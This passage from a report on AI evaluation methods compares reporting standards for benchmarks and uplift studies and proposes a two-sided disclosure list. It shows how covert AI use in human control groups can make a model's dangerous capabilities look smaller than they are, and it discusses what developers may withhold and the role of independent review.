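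Developers were not meeting the STREAM standard when it came out. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three frontier model reports from spring 2025 with the standard. All three included some of the recommended details, but many details appeared inconsistently and a few appeared in none of the reports.

### Newer reporting formats

STREAM's main criteria don't cover uplift studies, although an appendix recommends that researchers report their measures against contamination and any notable breaches. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) fills much of this gap with 33 guidelines. It lists unsanctioned AI use in control groups as a threat to a trial's validity and recommends monitoring for it. Its template for stating results includes the population, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect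 with its margin of error, and what the control group had instead. A claim that doesn't fit the template is probably stronger than the evidence supports.

The guidelines distinguish four levels of openness. Researchers can disclose what they did, share their materials and data, have an independent party verify them, or have others repeat the work. These levels help readers judge claims about AI use. For example, "We monitored participants" is a disclosure, but readers can't tell how well the monitoring worked until somebody else has examined the logs. The guidelines are untested, as their authors acknowledge, and nobody has yet shown that following them improves a study.

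*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that collects published results automatically. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result was missing. For 98.2% of the pairs of models and benchmarks, only one party had reported a result, so readers usually had no second measurement to compare. The system shows whether the developer or an outsider reported a score, which is a helpful warning sign. It also looks for prompts and model settings, but these wouldn't reveal that an employee had picked the best answer.

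*A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* introduces GUIDE-LLM, a checklist for researchers who use language models in their studies. One item covers the degree of human oversight and any filtering of the model's output. In the checklist completed for *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), the researchers state that participants talked to the AI directly. The same item would suit an AI entry in a contest, where the organisers need to know whether anyone saw the answers before submission.

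| Format | Main use | AI use by human participants | Human help for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Chemical and biological benchmarks | Permitted resources, and any compliance problems noticed | Prompts, tools, sampling and number of runs |
| *Principles and Guidelines* | Randomised trials | Monitoring and prevention of contamination | Mostly irrelevant, since participants are meant to steer the AI |
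| Evaluation Cards | Published benchmark results | General items on baselines and human subjects | Who reported the score, prompts and settings |
| GUIDE-LLM | Behavioural research | Mainly AI that researchers use deliberately | Human oversight and filtering of output |

None of these formats was designed for comparing humans with AI. A developer could complete every STREAM item, and readers still could not estimate how much covert AI use had changed the human score.

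### Labels for human contribution

Google DeepMind has proposed labelling AI-assisted mathematics as primarily human, collaborative or essentially autonomous. A result counts as essentially autonomous if AI produced the core mathematics without essential human intervention. A separate scale rates the result's importance, so that a trivial proof found by AI alone doesn't look like a major advance.

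A label describing how much of the mathematics an AI system did doesn't show how often the system failed. In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran its Aletheia system on 700 of Erdős's problems that a public database listed as open. The system returned 212 possible solutions, of which mathematicians could judge 200. Of these, 63 were technically correct, but only 13 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. Nine of those 13 problems already had a solution in the literature. Google DeepMind classed the results as essentially autonomous because people had corrected only minor inaccuracies. That label seems fair, and the company published the other figures too. A reader who saw only the label and a few successful proofs would have a much higher opinion of the system.

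Google DeepMind also published *interaction cards*, which list in order what people asked and what the AI contributed, and link to the original prompts and answers. The card for one paper shows that mathematicians posed a problem and an AI solved it. They then posed a harder one, Aletheia outlined a proof, and the mathematicians worked out the details. This is much more informative than the word "collaborative", but the card leaves out the other models that received the harder problem and produced nothing the mathematicians found useful. Every card should have a line for failed and unused attempts.

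Numbered levels are harder to interpret. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) defines six levels, from 0 to 5, by how much people intervene, and at level 4 the system formulates its own subsidiary questions. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on a new model, uses a scale that also ends at 5, but its level 4 systems work towards objectives that people have set. "Level 4" therefore means little unless the author names the scale. The ZGCM-1 team also rated its own work, giving different tasks levels from 2 to 4. Rating each task separately is sensible, since AI may run the experiments alone while people decide which ones to run. But self-ratings are weak evidence, and a short record of what people did would let readers rate the work themselves.

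### A two-sided disclosure list

The list below has seven items for each side of a comparison and fits on about a page. The right-hand column gives the entries for the invented study, in which 200 people took a test online, 34 were flagged, and the AI scored 70 out of 100. Details that are new here, such as the number of people who declined to take part, are also invented.

| Human side | Entry for the invented study |
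|---|---|
| Permitted tools | Web search with AI summaries hidden, and a calculator. No chatbots, agents or AI writing tools. |
| Enforcement | A written request with reasons. The test page recorded typing and pasting. Nobody supervised participants or checked for phones. |
| Detection method and error rates | A detector based on the typing and paste records. In trials, it caught 80 of 100 people who used AI and wrongly flagged 5 of 100 who did not. |
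| Estimated prevalence | The detector flagged 34 of 200 people (17%). Corrected for its errors, the estimate is 16%, with a 95% interval of about 7% to 25%. |
| Exclusions | None from the main result. |
| Refusals and withdrawals | Of 230 people invited, 18 declined after reading the ban on AI and 12 left before finishing. |
| Results each way | Mean of 44 with everyone, 41 without the flagged people, and 40 after correction (about 37 to 43). The correction uses a mean of 65 from 30 extra people who used AI openly. |

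| AI side | Entry for the invented study |
|---|---|
| Who ran it | The organisers, using a named public version of the model. |
| Prompts | One general prompt, which the developer submitted before seeing the problems. The report includes it in full. |
| Attempts | Five per problem, all counted. |
| Selection | None. The score of 70 is the average of all five attempts. |
| Web access | Search allowed, with a record of every page opened. The problems were unpublished. |
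| Changes to the harness | None after the problems arrived. The organisers restarted one attempt after a network failure. |
| Logs | Public, with the problem text removed until the organisers retire the test. |

The intervals in the first table account for uncertainty in the detector's error rates, so the one for prevalence is wider than the 9% to 23% that came from sampling error alone. Organisers already have the facts for most of the other entries, but measuring the detector's error rates takes substantial resources. Organisers without those resources should write "unknown" and give a range of results for different levels of AI use.

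### Reading the completed list

A reader should first identify exactly what the report claims. All three means in the list support a claim that the AI leads the average participant by at least 20 points. They don't settle whether it beats the best human, because nobody retested the top scorers in person.

The refusals matter little here. Including the 18 people who declined would have moved the corrected mean by less than two points, even if their average without AI had been as low as 20 or as high as 60. If half of those invited had refused, the effect could have been much larger.

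When a report leaves an entry blank, a reader can sometimes try plausible values. Suppose the report gave the observed mean of 44 and the mean of 65 for people using AI, but omitted the most important number, the share of participants who used AI. Earlier studies suggest that anything from a few per cent to a third of online participants might use AI, so the reader could try 3% and 33%. The unaided mean would then be between about 34 and 43, and the AI would lead by 27 to 36 points, so the claim of a 20-point lead would still hold.

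The effect of missing information is harder to estimate for AI entries than for human baselines, because a hint from a person can contribute anything from nothing to a whole solution. If a developer doesn't disclose who chose the answers, or publishes only "example" prompts instead of all of them, readers should treat the score as the joint work of the model and the developer's staff.

A team that looks carefully and reports 16% covert use gives readers more reason for confidence than a team that reports none and doesn't describe how it looked. A long disclosure therefore isn't necessarily a sign of a bad study. Reviewers and journalists should be careful not to punish teams for reporting what they find, or other teams will learn not to look.

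### How human comparisons affect decisions about risk

Many AI companies have published safety policies that commit them to testing models for dangerous capabilities. According to McCaslin and colleagues, such tests are also a key part of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Paskov and colleagues cite the same code as evidence that policymakers increasingly rely on uplift studies.

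The thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards often involve comparisons with people. In 2025, McCaslin and colleagues noted that Anthropic and OpenAI both treated a model as high-risk if it could help a malicious novice develop biological or chemical weapons, or if it could automate the work of a junior AI researcher. An uplift study is the most direct test of the first ability, and a baseline from junior researchers would help test the second.

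These thresholds are hard to apply if nobody has defined what the people may use. *Principles and Guidelines* points out that many thresholds don't specify whether the humans in the comparison have access to AI. It also found that organisations used "uplift" to mean different things. In 2024, for example, OpenAI used the word for improvements from one model version to the next, which can be measured without human participants.

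Some studies try to keep the baseline from rising with every new model by giving the control group roughly the online resources of 2023. This is difficult now that search results include pages written by AI. Whether researchers count those pages as contamination affects how much danger they attribute to the model.

### How a contaminated study makes a model look safer

Suppose a developer has decided to add safeguards if its model raises novices' success rate on a laboratory task by at least 15 percentage points. Without AI, 10% of novices succeed, and with the model 30% do. The true uplift is 20 points, so the safeguards are needed. But if 30% of the control group secretly use an equally helpful AI, the control group's success rate rises to 16%. The measured uplift is then 14 points, so the developer releases the model without the safeguards.

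The effect can look even smaller as a ratio. The model triples the success rate, but the study would report that the rate nearly doubles. In this example, the developer would make the wrong decision whenever more than a quarter of the control group cheated. When the result is close to the threshold, even a low estimate of cheating can change the decision. If the developer had assumed that only 10% of the control group used AI, it would have corrected the 14 points to about 15.6 and added the safeguards.

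The same fault can affect a benchmark with no control group. In one of McCaslin and colleagues' invented examples, a developer treats a score below 60%, the average for science undergraduates, as strong evidence that a model lacks a dangerous skill. If a quarter of those undergraduates had secretly used a better chatbot and averaged 72%, the rest would have averaged 56%. The developer would then treat a model's score of 58% as strong evidence that it lacks the skill, even though it did better than the unaided undergraduates.

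Contamination weakens a finding of danger much less. If the AI group does far better than a control group in which some people cheated by using AI, the true effect is probably even larger, and the developer has enough evidence to act. But when a developer uses a small measured uplift to justify weaker safeguards, regulators should require every item on the human side of the disclosure list.

Statistical rules can add to the problem. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends that new claims about AI's effects meet a P value threshold of 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. This reduces false alarms, but it also makes real dangers easier to miss if developers treat "not significant" as "safe". For small effects, the guidelines suggest a better method, *equivalence testing*, in which researchers set a limit in advance and test whether the effect is below it. In the Active Site trial, for example, the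 interval for the pooled effect reached 2.62 times the control group's success, so anyone who considered a doubling dangerous couldn't have ruled it out, whatever the P value.

Errors can also occur in the other direction. If unmotivated participants set the human baseline too low, as McCaslin and colleagues warn, a developer could add burdensome restrictions for no benefit. This is a good reason to report pay and effort alongside AI use.

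### What developers can reasonably withhold

Developers sometimes have good reasons for not publishing everything. The questions in a biological weapons test could teach someone how to make a weapon. A company's prompts and harness may have taken months to develop, and competitors could copy them. Publishing the exact rules for detecting AI use would help participants in the next study avoid detection.

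But secrecy already makes uplift studies hard to interpret. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees complained that readers of developers' reports often can't tell what a study involved: "Did they have a day to do the task? A week?" Three of the 16 studies the interviewees discussed were not expected to be published, because of security or commercial concerns. McCaslin and colleagues mention that Anthropic's Claude 4 report described a controlled trial of AI help with acquiring biological weapons, and warn that such tests are less valuable if outsiders can't examine the methods.

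Most of the disclosure list can be public without risk to security. Nobody could learn how to grow a virus from the share of a control group that secretly used a chatbot or the number of people who withdrew. A competitor would gain little from knowing how many attempts an AI entry had or whether an employee chose among them. Developers who withhold this information on security or commercial grounds should have to explain how anyone could misuse it.

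McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving truly sensitive details to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and including a statement from that party in the public report. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees similarly proposed different levels of access for different readers. Restricted sharing of this kind is much better than asking the public to trust the developer. It especially suits screen recordings and typing logs, because those also contain participants' private information.

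A trusted reviewer is still a weaker check than publication. *Principles and Guidelines* cites research that found significant coding errors in about a quarter of articles in fields where researchers must share their data and code. One reviewer with a few weeks may miss mistakes that many readers would eventually find. The developer may also choose the reviewer and control what the reviewer sees. Paskov and colleagues note that researchers can secure the right to publish by contract, but that this depends on their bargaining power.

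Reviewers should have the raw logs and the right to publish their disagreements without the developer's approval. They should report how many people in the control group used AI, how they checked, how the result changes under the highest plausible estimate of that number, and what evidence the developer refused to provide. A general assurance that the study was "rigorous" is not enough. Readers of METR's assessment of Anthropic, for example, at least knew that the company had removed evidence from it.

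A finding of little uplift shouldn't count as a reason to relax safeguards unless the public or an independent reviewer has seen how the control group behaved. The developer can keep those details secret, but it should then have to justify the model's release with other evidence.
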